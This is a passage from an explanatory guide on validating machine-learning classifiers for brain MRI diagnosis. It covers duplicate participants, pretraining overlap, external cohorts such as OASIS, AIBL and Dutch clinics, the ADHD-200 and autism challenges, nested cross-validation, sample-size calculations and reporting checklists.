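The method seems to miss few duplicates. The audit found all 54 pairs of records that genetic data had already confirmed as matches, which gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of 93% to 100%. It is less clear how many of the accepted pairs were wrong. The researcher judged all 9,802 pairs in 4.5 hours, or less than two seconds per pair. Another reviewer, at the University of Pennsylvania, applied the method to a different repository with a deliberately stricter standard and accepted 9% of the candidates, compared with 52% in the main audit. Identical twins add further uncertainty, because neither brain scans nor the genetic test can reliably distinguish them from one person with two identifiers. The 6.4% estimate therefore depends partly on one person's judgement.

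Its effect on a typical accuracy should be small. Suppose a researcher puts 80% of the identifiers in the training set. Nearly all the groups have two identifiers, so each duplicated identifier in the test set has about an 80% chance that its partner is in training. About 6.4% × 0.8 = 5.1% of the test identifiers would then belong to people the network has already seen. If the network is right about 75% of new people and recognition corrected every one of its errors on those 5.1%, its accuracy would rise by

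0.051 × 25 = 1.3 points.

This is tiny compared with the effect of a slice-level split. But it is an average over the whole repository, and the overlap between two data sets could be much larger. Most of the groups Li and colleagues found span more than one data set, so the risk is greatest when someone trains on one study and uses another as an independent test. Keeping each participant's scans together within a study does not prevent this overlap, because the same person has a different identifier in each study.

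### Test patients in the pretraining data

A related question arises on a much larger scale with foundation models, which learn general features from huge scan collections, usually without diagnoses, before researchers adapt them to particular tasks. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the foundation model Neuro-JEPA, pretrained on 1.55 million scans of 282,693 patients from the archive of one large health system. The researchers then tested it on patients from three health systems and on 12 public data sets, including ADNI, OASIS and PPMI.

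If the pretraining archive includes a test patient's scans, the model has already been trained on images of that person's brain. Splitting the data by patient when adapting the model to a diagnosis does not remove this overlap, because the pretraining happened earlier.

The consequences depend on whether the pretraining used diagnoses. If it did, the model could learn to link a person's brain with their diagnosis, as in a slice-level split. Wen and colleagues counted this kind of pretraining as leakage. Without diagnoses, the model can't memorise the answer, but its features may still fit those people's scans better than strangers' scans. The score would then somewhat overstate performance on new patients, though probably by much less than if the model had trained on the test patients' diagnoses.

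The results for Neuro-JEPA can't show how much this matters. Its lead over other foundation models was larger at two hospitals that Huang and colleagues describe as internal than at Massachusetts General Hospital, where its AUC was only about 0.016 higher than that of the closest competitor, NeuroVFM. Overlapping patients could contribute to this pattern, but so could familiar scanners, a similar mix of diseases, or differences between the hospitals' tasks.

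A direct test would compare two groups of patients from the same hospital, matched for diagnosis, age and scanner, where only one group has scans in the pretraining archive. For public data sets, forming these groups would require comparing the scans themselves, as the repository audit did, because a hospital patient who volunteers for ADNI receives a new identifier there.

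## Tests on new patients: other hospitals, blind competitions and clinical use

Even with a clean patient-level split, the training and test patients come from one study, so they all met the same entry rules and were scanned on a limited set of machines. External validation tests a finished model on people from a different cohort, hospital or scanner. Few Alzheimer's papers include it. When researchers have tried it, some models kept nearly all their accuracy and others lost about 30 points.

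### From ADNI to AIBL and OASIS

The slice networks that Wen and colleagues trained on ADNI were about as accurate on AIBL but scored roughly ten points lower on OASIS. The team ran the same tests on three-dimensional networks that used the whole brain, 36 separate blocks of it, or only the area around the hippocampus, a structure that Alzheimer's disease damages early. For comparison, they also tested a linear support vector machine that used maps of grey matter. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for models trained on each person's first scan, with the numbers of people that Wen and colleagues report.

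| Model | Cross-validation | New ADNI participants (200) | AIBL (505) | OASIS (154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 82 | 82 | 83 | 67 |
| Hippocampus | 88 | 89 | 84 | 69 |
| 36 blocks | 81 | 81 | 81 | 64 |
| Support vector machine | 88 | 88 | 88 | 70 |

For these four models, cross-validation by patient predicted the score on new ADNI participants to within one point. Scores on AIBL were similar, except that the hippocampus network lost five points. On OASIS, scores were 15 to 20 points lower than on the new ADNI participants. The margin of error is about 7 points with 154 people and 5 points with 200, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. But all four models were tested on the same 154 people, so their drops are not independent evidence.

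The diagnoses differ between the cohorts. In ADNI and AIBL, a physician makes the diagnosis after a series of tests, and mild cognitive impairment is a separate category. OASIS offers only the Clinical Dementia Rating, and Wen and colleagues counted everyone rated above 0 as having Alzheimer's disease. Of the 787 ADNI participants with mild cognitive impairment, 785 had a rating of 0.5, which would have counted as Alzheimer's disease in OASIS.

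The OASIS patients were also at an earlier stage on average. Of the 78 patients, 56 (72%) had a rating of 0.5 (very mild), compared with 160 of the 336 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's disease (48%). Even if a network's sensitivity were 50 points lower for very mild cases than for the others, raising their share by 24 points would lower overall sensitivity by only 12 points and balanced accuracy by 6. The difference in stage therefore probably explains less than half of the drop. The rest could come from OASIS patients whom an ADNI physician would have diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment, from differences in the images, or from both.

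Some evidence suggests that the images differed. After the software had aligned each brain to a standard template, a quality check rejected the scans of 39 of the 193 OASIS participants, or 20%. In AIBL it rejected seven scans, and no participant dropped out as a result. The scores in the table leave out the 39 people, but a hospital using the same software would have had no answer for them.

A harder task is to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Six networks scored 69% to 74% among new ADNI participants, but only 44% to 64% in AIBL. Wen and colleagues suggest that age may be responsible, since the AIBL group was several years older. However, the AIBL group included only 33 people, 13 who remained stable and 20 who progressed, so the margin of error is about 17 points. All six AIBL scores are compatible with guessing,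 and the higher ones are also compatible with the roughly 70% in ADNI.

### A test in Dutch memory clinics

OASIS and AIBL are research cohorts. Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, came closer to clinical practice by testing on memory-clinic patients from eight Dutch university medical centres. They trained a three-dimensional convolutional network and a support vector machine on 336 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's disease and 520 controls. The Dutch test group had 199 people with Alzheimer's disease and 138 with subjective cognitive decline, who worry about their memory but have no measurable impairment.

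The team also used the models, without retraining them, to predict which of 859 people in ADNI and 139 in the Dutch group would progress from mild cognitive impairment to dementia. The table gives the AUC in ADNI before the arrow and in the Dutch group after it.

| Task | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or control | 0.940 → 0.896 | 0.933 → 0.876 |
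| Progression to dementia | 0.756 → 0.665 | 0.742 → 0.702 |

The AUC for diagnosis fell by only 0.04 to 0.06, although the Dutch scans came from three manufacturers' machines, at two magnetic field strengths and with 11 scanning protocols. Bron and colleagues point out that both studies used similar diagnostic criteria and combined several sites. For the models in the table, software had also converted every scan into a map of grey matter density, aligned to a common template and adjusted for head size, which probably removed some of the differences between scanners.

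The Dutch test may also have been easier because its controls were younger than its patients. The patients were 73 years old on average and the controls 63, whereas the average ages of the two ADNI groups were within a year of each other. If ages follow a bell curve with the spreads the paper reports, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 in the Dutch group and 0.53 in ADNI. The models were unlikely to learn age as a sign of disease from ADNI, where it hardly separated the groups. But younger controls tend to have less brain shrinkage and so look healthier. With controls as old as the patients, the AUC might have fallen further.

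Accuracy fell more clearly than AUC. For the support vector machine, the AUC intervals for the two cohorts just overlapped, but the accuracy intervals did not. This may be because a threshold that suits ADNI is too high or too low for a Dutch clinic, so a model can rank new patients well and still misdiagnose more of them.

### Re-running published models

Wen and Bron tested models that their own teams had built. *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data* (2025) re-ran three published open-code models on the original kind of data, then moved them between ADNI and OASIS. All three distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. The table gives accuracies in per cent. For the model by Tomassini and colleagues, the first two figures come from ADNI and OASIS combined.

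| Model | Published | Re-run | Trained on ADNI, tested on OASIS | Trained on OASIS, tested on ADNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, slices | 99.1 | 98.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 |
| Mehmood and colleagues, slices | 98.7 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 64.0 |
| Tomassini and colleagues, whole scans | 86 | 58 | 50 | 48 |

Two of the three models lost most of their published advantage before they were tested on a new cohort. The Mehmood model's accuracy fell by 24.5 points when the researchers re-ran it on ADNI, then rose by four points on OASIS. Comparing the OASIS result directly with the published 98.7% would wrongly attribute to the new patients a loss that had already occurred on ADNI. Wen and colleagues mention a similar case, in which two teams ran another group's published code and both got 82% instead of 99%.

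The model by Jain and colleagues did reproduce, which the 2025 study treats as support for wider clinical use. But the results suggest that its scores may have been inflated by having slices from the same person in both the training and test sets. The model scored 98% within ADNI and 96% within OASIS, but only about 67% when it moved from either cohort to the other. Yagis and colleagues found almost the same two levels without changing cohorts: 94% to 99% when they split ADNI or OASIS slices at random, and 66% to 70% when they split by patient. The evaluation describes an 80:20 split but not whether it kept each person's slices together. If it did not, re-running the code would reproduce an inflated score as reliably as a valid one.

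Real differences between the cohorts could produce the same pattern, so this is only a suspicion. Splitting by patient within ADNI would settle it. If the ADNI score then fell to about 67%, the model would be doing as well on OASIS as on ADNI.

The evaluation doesn't report how many people it included, so we can't calculate margins of error. It suggests that the changes for the Mehmood model may be too small to be statistically significant, but readers can't check this.

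### The ADHD-200 competition

Researchers who run their own external test can still try several models and report the best. Blind competitions make this much harder, because the organisers withhold the test diagnoses until everyone has submitted.

The ADHD-200 Global Competition of 2011 asked teams to use functional MRI to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children and young adults. Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012) report in *ADHD-200 Global Competition* that the organisers released the scans and diagnoses of 776 people, but only the scans of another 197. Teams had to decide whether each of the 197 was healthy or had the combined or inattentive type of ADHD. Points depended on both the basic diagnosis and the type, according to *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis*, by the team that came fifth.

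Brown and colleagues, the best of the 21 teams in the competition, reached 62.5% accuracy without using the scans. Their simple classifier used each person's age, sex, handedness, IQ scores and scanning site. They had also tried several methods based on functional MRI, but none did as well. The organisers later released the diagnoses of 171 test participants, of whom 94 (55%) were healthy. Given a margin of error of about 7 points, the best entry was only slightly more accurate than calling everyone healthy.

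Personal details helped predict diagnosis partly because of who took part. Boys made up 82% of the training participants with combined-type ADHD but only 52% of the healthy ones. Because brain size differs between the sexes, an imaging model could detect sex from the scans and appear to have found a sign of ADHD.

The scanning site was a less reliable clue. Among the training participants with good-quality scans, all 66 from the University of Pittsburgh were healthy. In the released part of the test set, four of the nine from Pittsburgh had ADHD. If a model had learned to label everyone from Pittsburgh healthy, cross-validation would not have revealed the mistake, because the model would have been right about all 66. The mistake would have shown up only in a test set with a different mix of diagnoses, such as this one, where the model would have misclassified the four participants with ADHD.

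### The autism challenge

Published classifiers for autism have accuracies between 60% and 90%, according to *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*. A few papers report higher accuracies. Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, cite one with an accuracy above 95%, based on 50 autistic people and 42 controls. They organised a competition in 2018, with data from more than 2,000 people, to find out how well autism could be detected from MRI in a blind test.

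Participants could download data from 1,150 people to develop their methods, but they never received the scans or diagnoses of the 967 people in the hidden set. They submitted code, which a central server trained on the public data. The organisers then ranked each team's chosen entry by its AUC on the hidden set and awarded prizes to the top ten of the 61 teams.

A combination of the ten best entries had an AUC of 0.80 on the hidden set. The organisers later tested it on EU-AIMS, a European study that had not contributed to the competition, and the AUC fell to 0.72. The table compares the three groups, with the figure for autistic people before the figure for controls.

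| Group | People | Female (%) | Mean age | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public set | 1,150 | 14 / 25 | 17.2 / 16.9 | used for training |
| Hidden set | 967 | 12 / 32 | 14.6 / 20.6 | 0.80 |
| EU-AIMS | 628 | 27 / 35 | 16.6 / 17.0 | 0.72 |

The difference of 0.08 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05, so it probably isn't due to chance alone. Choosing the ten winners by their scores on the hidden set must have raised the 0.80 a little, but with 967 people the effect should be small.

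The make-up of the hidden set may have contributed more. Ranking every male as more likely to be autistic than every female would give an AUC of 0.60 in the hidden set, compared with 0.54 in EU-AIMS. A model could have learned this from the public set, where the autistic group also had a higher proportion of males than the controls. The hidden controls were also six years older than the autistic participants, although the organisers had tried to balance age and sex when they divided the data. Part of the fall from 0.80 to 0.72 may therefore have occurred because these differences made the hidden set easier. New scanners and recruitment methods in EU-AIMS could account for the rest.

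Traut and colleagues also saw entries that did well in cross-validation on the public data but not on new people, even though the prizes depended only on the hidden set. The likely cause is selection bias from repeatedly tuning a method to raise its cross-validation score.

The hidden set included 56 people from a Paris hospital who were also in the collection from which the public set came. Keeping diagnoses secret doesn't prevent leakage if the same people's diagnoses are already available under another identifier. The organisers noticed the overlap only after the competition, and removed these people before the analyses described here. This changed the order of the ten best entries somewhat (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.77).

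### From research cohorts to hospital patients

Large hospital archives contain the variety of patients and scanners that research cohorts lack. Huang and colleagues tested their foundation model, Neuro-JEPA, in three health systems. At two New York hospitals, its task was to detect ten conditions, including dementia, that the team identified from electronic health records. At Massachusetts General Hospital, it was to detect 15 radiological findings, such as atrophy, swelling and dead tissue from a stroke.

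The team trained Neuro-JEPA further on labelled scans for each task and data set, so these results show how well its general features adapt when a hospital can supply its own labelled examples. They do not show how an unchanged diagnostic model performs at a new hospital, which the test in the Dutch clinics measured using models trained only on ADNI.

The diagnosis that researchers treat as correct, called the reference standard, also limits what a test can establish. Bron and colleagues relied on clinical diagnoses and acknowledge that some may have been wrong. If 10% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's own, a model that is right about 90% of patients will appear to be right about

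0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

The second term covers patients for whom the model and the doctor make the same mistake. A hospital that diagnoses patients less carefully than the original study did will therefore record a lower accuracy, even if the model works just as well there.

An imperfect reference diagnosis can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease* notes that doctors typically use MRI when diagnosing dementia, both to look for shrinkage and to rule out other causes. If the reference diagnosis rests partly on the scan, a model that detects shrinkage will match that diagnosis more often than it matches the patient's true condition. For one task, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the model's answers with amyloid PET, a separate scan that detects one of the proteins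 that build up in Alzheimer's disease.

Most tests also leave out the patients who are hardest to diagnose. Of the 556 Dutch participants who met the entry criteria and had usable scans, 219 had mild cognitive impairment and were left out when the team tested the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The study excluded people with other forms of dementia. An AUC of 0.9 for separating Alzheimer's disease from subjective complaints is little evidence that a model can tell Alzheimer's disease from another dementia. Menezes and colleagues describe the same gap across the field, where most models sort a single set of measurements into categories fixed in advance, while doctors follow patients over time and combine many kinds of evidence, often in people with several illnesses at once.

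A prospective study comes closer to the way a clinic would use a model. Researchers enrol patients as they arrive, record the model's answer before anyone knows the final diagnosis, and compare the two later. This prevents them from choosing convenient cases afterwards and shows how often a scan is unusable. The tests in this section instead applied models to existing scans, mostly of people with a known diagnosis. The 2025 review *Leveraging AI-Driven Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Early Detection and Social Function Prediction* reports that many promising autism findings from small studies have not been replicated in independent samples, and calls for large prospective studies at several sites.

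### How far one external result reaches

An external cohort provides many new patients but only one new setting. The confidence interval for a score in OASIS estimates how much the score might change with other people recruited and scanned in the same way, but not how much it might change at another hospital.

The whole-brain network that Wen and colleagues trained illustrates the difference. It scored 82%, 83% and 67% in its three test groups, a standard deviation of 9 points. If we treat these groups as a random sample of possible settings, the usual formula for a 95% prediction interval gives

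77 ± 4.30 × 9.0 × √(1 + 1/3) = 77 ± 45.

So the score in a fourth setting could be anything from 33% to 100%. This calculation is crude, because nobody chose the cohorts at random and one of them was part of ADNI. But it shows why two or three successes don't guarantee another, even when each cohort included hundreds of people. An external cohort that shares participants with the training data is even weaker evidence.

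A fall in accuracy isn't enough to identify its cause, because moving to another cohort usually changes several things at once. The scanners may differ, and MRI brightness has no fixed scale. The whole-brain network scored 50%, no better than guessing, until Wen and colleagues rescaled the brightness of every scan to the same range. Recruitment also affects participants' age, sex and stage of disease, and diagnostic rules determine who counts as a patient.

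Comparing the cohorts suggests that diagnostic rules and recruitment affect accuracy more than scanners do, at least after careful image processing. Accuracy held in AIBL, which resembles ADNI in both diagnostic criteria and imaging. It fell only slightly in the Dutch clinics, where the criteria were similar but the scanners varied more, and fell much further in OASIS, where both the criteria and the imaging differed. Three cohorts and two sets of models are too few to be sure, however.

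Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Scanning the same volunteers on two machines isolates the effect of the scanner. Comparing patients of the same age and stage in both cohorts removes much of the effect of recruitment. To isolate the effect of the labels, specialists could rediagnose the OASIS participants by ADNI's criteria, where the clinical records allow it, and researchers could rescore the same predictions. Any change in accuracy would come from the diagnoses, since the people, scans and model would be the same.

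## What to do before making a clinical claim

A clinical claim is a prediction about new patients whose diagnosis is still uncertain. The steps below turn a collection of scans into evidence for such a claim. Their order matters because a later step can't fix a mistake in an earlier one. For example, testing a model at another hospital proves little if some of the test patients were already in the training data.

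### Write down the purpose

Researchers should first state which patients the model is for, which diagnoses it has to tell apart, and what a doctor will do with the result. These answers determine whom to recruit and which errors matter most. If the model selects memory-clinic patients for further examination, missing a case is the worse error, and the study needs people with other dementias as well as healthy volunteers. If a positive result could lead to treatment, false alarms become dangerous because, according to *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, the new Alzheimer's drugs carry a risk of brain abnormalities that affect 10% to 40% of patients.

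The statement should also name one main score and the lowest value at which the model would be useful. Otherwise a researcher can calculate a dozen scores and emphasise the best one.

### Establish who is in the data, then split

The next step is to list the people in the collection and link every scan to the person it shows. Researchers can also search for copies without training a model. Li and Oluwadare gave each of their 3,064 tumour slices a hash, a code calculated from the pixels that changes if any pixel does, and found no exact duplicates. They then screened about 4.69 million pairs of shrunken slices and examined the 33,432 most similar pairs at full size. No pair from different patients reached a correlation of 0.95. Researchers can still practise on a collection whose patient identifiers can't be recovered, but it can't support a clinical claim.

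Researchers should divide the people into training and test sets only after that. They must do this before they select features, make augmented copies or rebalance the diagnoses, because each of these steps can carry information from the test people into training. They should keep all of a person's visits and repeat scans in the same set, and save the list of who is in which set so that others can check it.

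Keeping all of a person's slices on the same side of the train-test split matters even when a model makes no diagnosis. In *FDNet*, Korkmaz and Bingöl (2026) trained networks to outline the hippocampus and measured overlap with the correct outline using the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match. On ADNI slices, the score was 0.934 when slices from the same person could be on both sides of the split, and 0.905 for the best version when they could not. Part of the drop may be because the stricter test also used one fixed test set instead of five-fold cross-validation.

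### Tune inside the training data

Most networks have settings that someone must choose, such as the size of each training step. Nested cross-validation is a way to choose them without using data from the people held out for testing. With 200 people and 20 candidate settings, it works as follows.

1. Divide the people into five outer folds of 40 and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other 160 into five inner folds of 32. Train a network with each setting on 128 people and score it on the remaining 32, until every inner fold has served once.
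3. Choose the setting with the best average score and retrain the network on all 160 people.
4. Test this network once on the 40 people set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other outer folds.

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings takes 5 × (20 × 5 + 1) = 505 training runs, including one final refit per outer fold. At an hour each, that is about three weeks. Every choice that depends on the data belongs inside the inner loop, including when to stop training and the probability threshold for a positive result.

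The five rounds may choose different settings, so the final score applies to the whole recipe rather than to one particular network. To get a network for clinical use, researchers apply the recipe to all 200 people. That leaves no one to test the network on, which is one reason it needs a new cohort.

Another option is to fix every setting in advance. Li and Oluwadare trained each network for exactly ten passes through the data and always tested the final version, so they had nothing to tune. Fixed settings may reduce accuracy somewhat, but they remove a source of bias and nearly all of the computing.

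### Give each person one answer

A doctor needs one diagnosis per patient, so researchers must decide how to combine the slices before they see any test results. A reasonable default is to average the predicted probabilities rather than multiply the evidence as if the slices were independent. If a network gives a 60% probability of disease for each of 50 slices, the average is 60%, but multiplying the odds of 1.5 to 1 gives 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million to one. Researchers must still check how well the average is calibrated across patients, because a network that is well calibrated for slices may not be for patients.

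In *MambaKAN*, Gao and Hu (2026) used this averaging on functional MRI recordings from 174 ADNI participants. They cut each recording into 54 time windows, with neighbouring windows sharing 93% of their data, and combined the 54 predictions into one diagnosis. They also kept all of a person's recordings on one side of the split.

Their 95.1% accuracy in telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition was still measured on few people. The test set was a fifth of the cohort, or about six people with Alzheimer's disease and ten healthy ones. If the network got 15 of those 16 right, its accuracy would be 93.8%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 70% to almost 100%. No whole number of correct answers out of 16 gives 95.1%, so the figure may be an average over several runs, or it may count scans rather than people (the cohort had 563 scans).

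### Compare the network with simpler rules

The results should include the number of people with each diagnosis in the training and test sets, and confidence intervals calculated over people rather than slices. They should also include the majority baseline and a simple rule that uses only age and sex. Researchers can fit this rule on the same people used to train the network, using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability.

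In the Kaggle version of OASIS-1, most healthy people are much younger than the patients, so a rule based on age would do well without any scan. A network that can't beat this rule has not been shown to detect disease. A network that clearly beats a well-fitted rule must be using something other than age, because a scan can't show someone's age more accurately than their date of birth does. It could still be using differences between scanners, so studies with several hospitals should also compare the network with a rule based only on where each person was scanned.

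Researchers should evaluate the network and the simple rule on the same people in the test set, so that they can use the cluster bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores.

### Shuffle the diagnoses

A random-label check tests the whole procedure for leakage. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses among the people, give all of a person's slices the same diagnosis, and repeat everything from the split onwards. With two diagnoses, balanced accuracy should then be close to 50%. Ordinary accuracy is a poor choice because it can be well above 50% without a leak if the cohort is unbalanced. One shuffle is enough to expose a severe leak, and several can reveal smaller ones.

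The check can miss two problems. Shuffling breaks the link between diagnosis and age, so the check can't show that a network diagnoses people by their age. It can also miss a person with two identifiers, because the shuffle may give each identifier a different diagnosis, and then recognising the person no longer helps the network. Researchers therefore still need the age-and-sex rule and the search for duplicates.

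### Freeze the model and test it elsewhere

Before the external test, researchers should save the complete model, including the image processing, the choice of slices, the network's weights, the rule for combining slices and the threshold for a positive result. A hash of these files lets others confirm that nothing changed afterwards. If the team adjusts the model because of a disappointing result, the external cohort has become training data, and the adjusted model needs a new external cohort.

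The external cohort should match the patients and purpose that the team wrote down at the start, and the team must check that nobody in it was in the training data. The team should also include scans that the software can't process in the results. A model that is right on 80% of usable scans but can't process 20% of all scans gives a correct answer for only 64% of patients.

A hospital may need its own threshold because its patients or scanners differ. It can choose one using some of its patients, as long as it tests that threshold on others.

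### Find out whether decisions improve

An accurate model can still be useless if it doesn't change what doctors do, or if it leads to too many needless examinations. Net benefit weighs patients found against false alarms:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of people flagged correctly and wrongly, n is everyone tested, and t is the risk of disease at which a doctor would just consider a referral worthwhile. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine needless referrals to find one patient.

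In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, the classifier flags 45 patients and 95 healthy people out of 1,000. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.045 − 0.095/9 = 0.034, equivalent to finding 34 patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Referring nobody scores zero and referring everybody scores −0.056, so using the classifier is the best of the three options. But if the next step is risky and doctors would accept only one false alarm per patient found, the classifier's net benefit is 0.045 − 0.095 = −0.050, and referring nobody would be better.

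This calculation assumes that doctors follow the model's advice. If the model stays accurate in a prospective study where doctors don't see its predictions, a randomised trial can compare doctors who see them with doctors who don't. Suppose doctors choose the right next step for 70% of patients without the model. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, a trial needs about 291 patients in each group if the model raises that figure to 80%, and about 1,250 in each group if it raises it to 75%. Both sample sizes assume that patients' outcomes are independent, so a trial that randomises whole clinics or doctors instead of individual patients needs more patients.

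### How many people to test

Turning the formula for the margin of error around gives the number of people needed for a margin d:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d².

For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 people. Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, and a sensitivity of 90% with the same margin requires about 139 of them. If 10% of the people arriving at a clinic have the disease, a study there would need to enroll roughly 1,390 people in a row.

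| Margin (points) | People tested, accuracy 80% | People with the disease, sensitivity 90% | People enrolled at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 62 | 35 | 350 |
| ±5 | 246 | 139 | 1,390 |
| ±3 | 683 | 385 | 3,850 |

These people are for testing, in addition to everyone used for training. The number with the disease also varies by chance, so about half of studies that enrol 1,390 people will include fewer than 139 patients with it. Enrolling about 1,540 gives a 90% chance of including at least 139.

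A margin of 5 points may still be too wide. With 246 people and an accuracy of 80%, the interval runs from 75% to 85%, which includes the 78% that a majority rule scores on the Kaggle collection. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take 1,537 people, although comparing the network and the rule on the same people may require fewer.

Patients from one hospital also resemble each other, just as slices from one person do. If ten hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients, and the correlation between the model's results for two patients in the same hospital is 0.01, the study needs about 160 people with the disease instead of 139. If the correlation is 0.1, ten hospitals can't provide the equivalent of more than 100 independent patients, however many each one enrols, so the study would need more hospitals.

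### What a study of 40 people can claim

*Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, the Parkinson's study with four test people, lacked the resources for repeated splits with confidence intervals. With enough computing time, the following design would be better for its 20 patients and 20 controls.

1. Fix the network, its settings, the length of training and the rule for combining slices in advance, because the training set is too small for reliable tuning.
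2. Divide the people into five folds, each with four patients and four controls. Train on 32 people, test on the other eight, and continue until everyone has one diagnosis from a network that did not train on them.
3. Repeat this with 20 random divisions and report all 20 results, including the worst.
4. Repeat the procedure with shuffled diagnoses.

Having equal numbers of patients and controls in each fold avoids a problem with leave-one-out testing, which the paper recommends as an alternative. When a patient is left out, the training set has 19 patients and 20 controls, so a network that has learned nothing may favour "control", and when a control is left out, it may favour "patient". A rule that always predicts the more common diagnosis in the training set would be wrong about all 40 people.

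The 20 repeats show how much the result depends on the division into folds, but they involve only 40 people. If a typical repeat gets 26 of them right, the accuracy is 65%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 48% to 79%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the networks share training data. If all 40 results were independent, ruling out guessing would take at least 27 correct diagnoses, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 65% would get that many only 44% of the time.

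Such a study can reasonably support a claim of feasibility, meaning that the scans were usable, training worked, and accuracy was between guessing and about 80%. It can also help researchers plan a larger study. For example, if the software processes all 40 scans without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 9%. The study can't support a claim about diagnosing new patients or a ranking of networks that differ by a few points. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) includes a feasibility study among the goals that authors can declare, so a small study need not be presented as a diagnostic test.

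### When the disease is rare

One objection is that some diseases will never provide 139 patients for a test, let alone more to train a network. Requiring these numbers might prevent people with rare diseases from ever benefiting from such models.

Researchers can measure specificity precisely even when patients are scarce, because healthy people and people with similar but more common diseases are easier to recruit. Specificity matters a great deal for a rare disease. If one person in 1,000 has the disease and a model has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about 8% of the people it flags have the disease. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 people without the disease.

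Pooling data from several hospitals or countries provides more patients. It also requires data-sharing agreements, mixes different scanners and diagnostic rules, and raises the risk that one person appears under two identifiers. If most patients come from specialist centres and most controls from elsewhere, a network can learn to recognise the centre. Each hospital therefore needs to contribute both patients and controls.

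Researchers can then train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each hospital. With 12 patients at each of 12 hospitals, the pooled test has 144 patients, enough for a margin of about 5 points if the hospitals give similar results. The result for any single hospital remains very uncertain. If the model finds 11 of the 12 patients at one hospital, the confidence interval for sensitivity there runs from 62% to almost 100%.

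A simpler model, such as one that uses a few brain measurements chosen in advance, needs fewer people for training than a deep network but just as many for testing. It may miss patterns that a network could find in a large cohort, although in the OASIS benchmark of 198 older people, networks did little or no better than models that used a table of measurements.

The objection is therefore a good reason to accept wider intervals for rare diseases, especially if a positive result only leads to a specialist's opinion, but it doesn't justify omitting the intervals or counting slices instead of patients.

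### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Several groups of researchers and journal editors have turned parts of this procedure into checklists. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what authors should report about any model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome. The CLAIM checklist (Tejani and colleagues) covers AI for medical images. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging how well a team developed a model and whether its test was biased. The table quotes these checklists' items on splitting and sample size.

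| Guideline | Splitting | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Describe "whether the data were partitioned"; training and evaluation data should have "no overlap in participants" | "justify that the study size was sufficient to answer the research question" |
| CLAIM, 2024 update | Image sets should generally be "disjoint at the patient level or higher" | "Describe the size of the testing set and how it was determined" |
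| PROBAST+AI | "was there evidence that data leakage was avoided?" | "Was there evidence that the sample size was reasonable?" |

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that measure how accurately an AI test diagnoses a disease, so it is the closest fit for a study testing a finished brain-scan classifier. Other guidelines apply once a model reaches patients, such as DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation and CONSORT-AI for trials.

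A study can follow a reporting guideline and still be unsound. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, so an author could follow it by openly reporting that slices from the same person were in both the training and test data. PROBAST+AI is the tool for judging whether that overlap matters. Its questions include whether researchers who used cross-validation repeated every step of model development inside it, and whether researchers tested the model on data they had not rebalanced. Moons and colleagues also separate bias from imprecision, so a low risk of bias doesn't mean that a test included enough people.

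Collins and colleagues write, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A test supports a claim about particular patients in a particular setting, so the model needs a new test in each new setting.

### Whether authors follow them

Reviews of medical imaging papers suggest that many authors leave out details needed to judge a test. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* (Bhandari, Scott and colleagues, 2023) scored 138 studies of brain tumours against the original CLAIM checklist. The studies met an average of 20 of its 42 items, and the best met 31. But they date from 2018 to 2021 and CLAIM appeared in 2020, so many of the researchers could not have used it.

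*Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a newer review of AI for dental X-rays (2026), found better scores but the same weak points. The studies it covered met an average of 73% of the CLAIM items, but none had tested its model on external data, and only one had justified its sample size. A total score gives these items the same weight as a funding statement, so a fairly high score can hide the omissions that matter most for a clinical claim.

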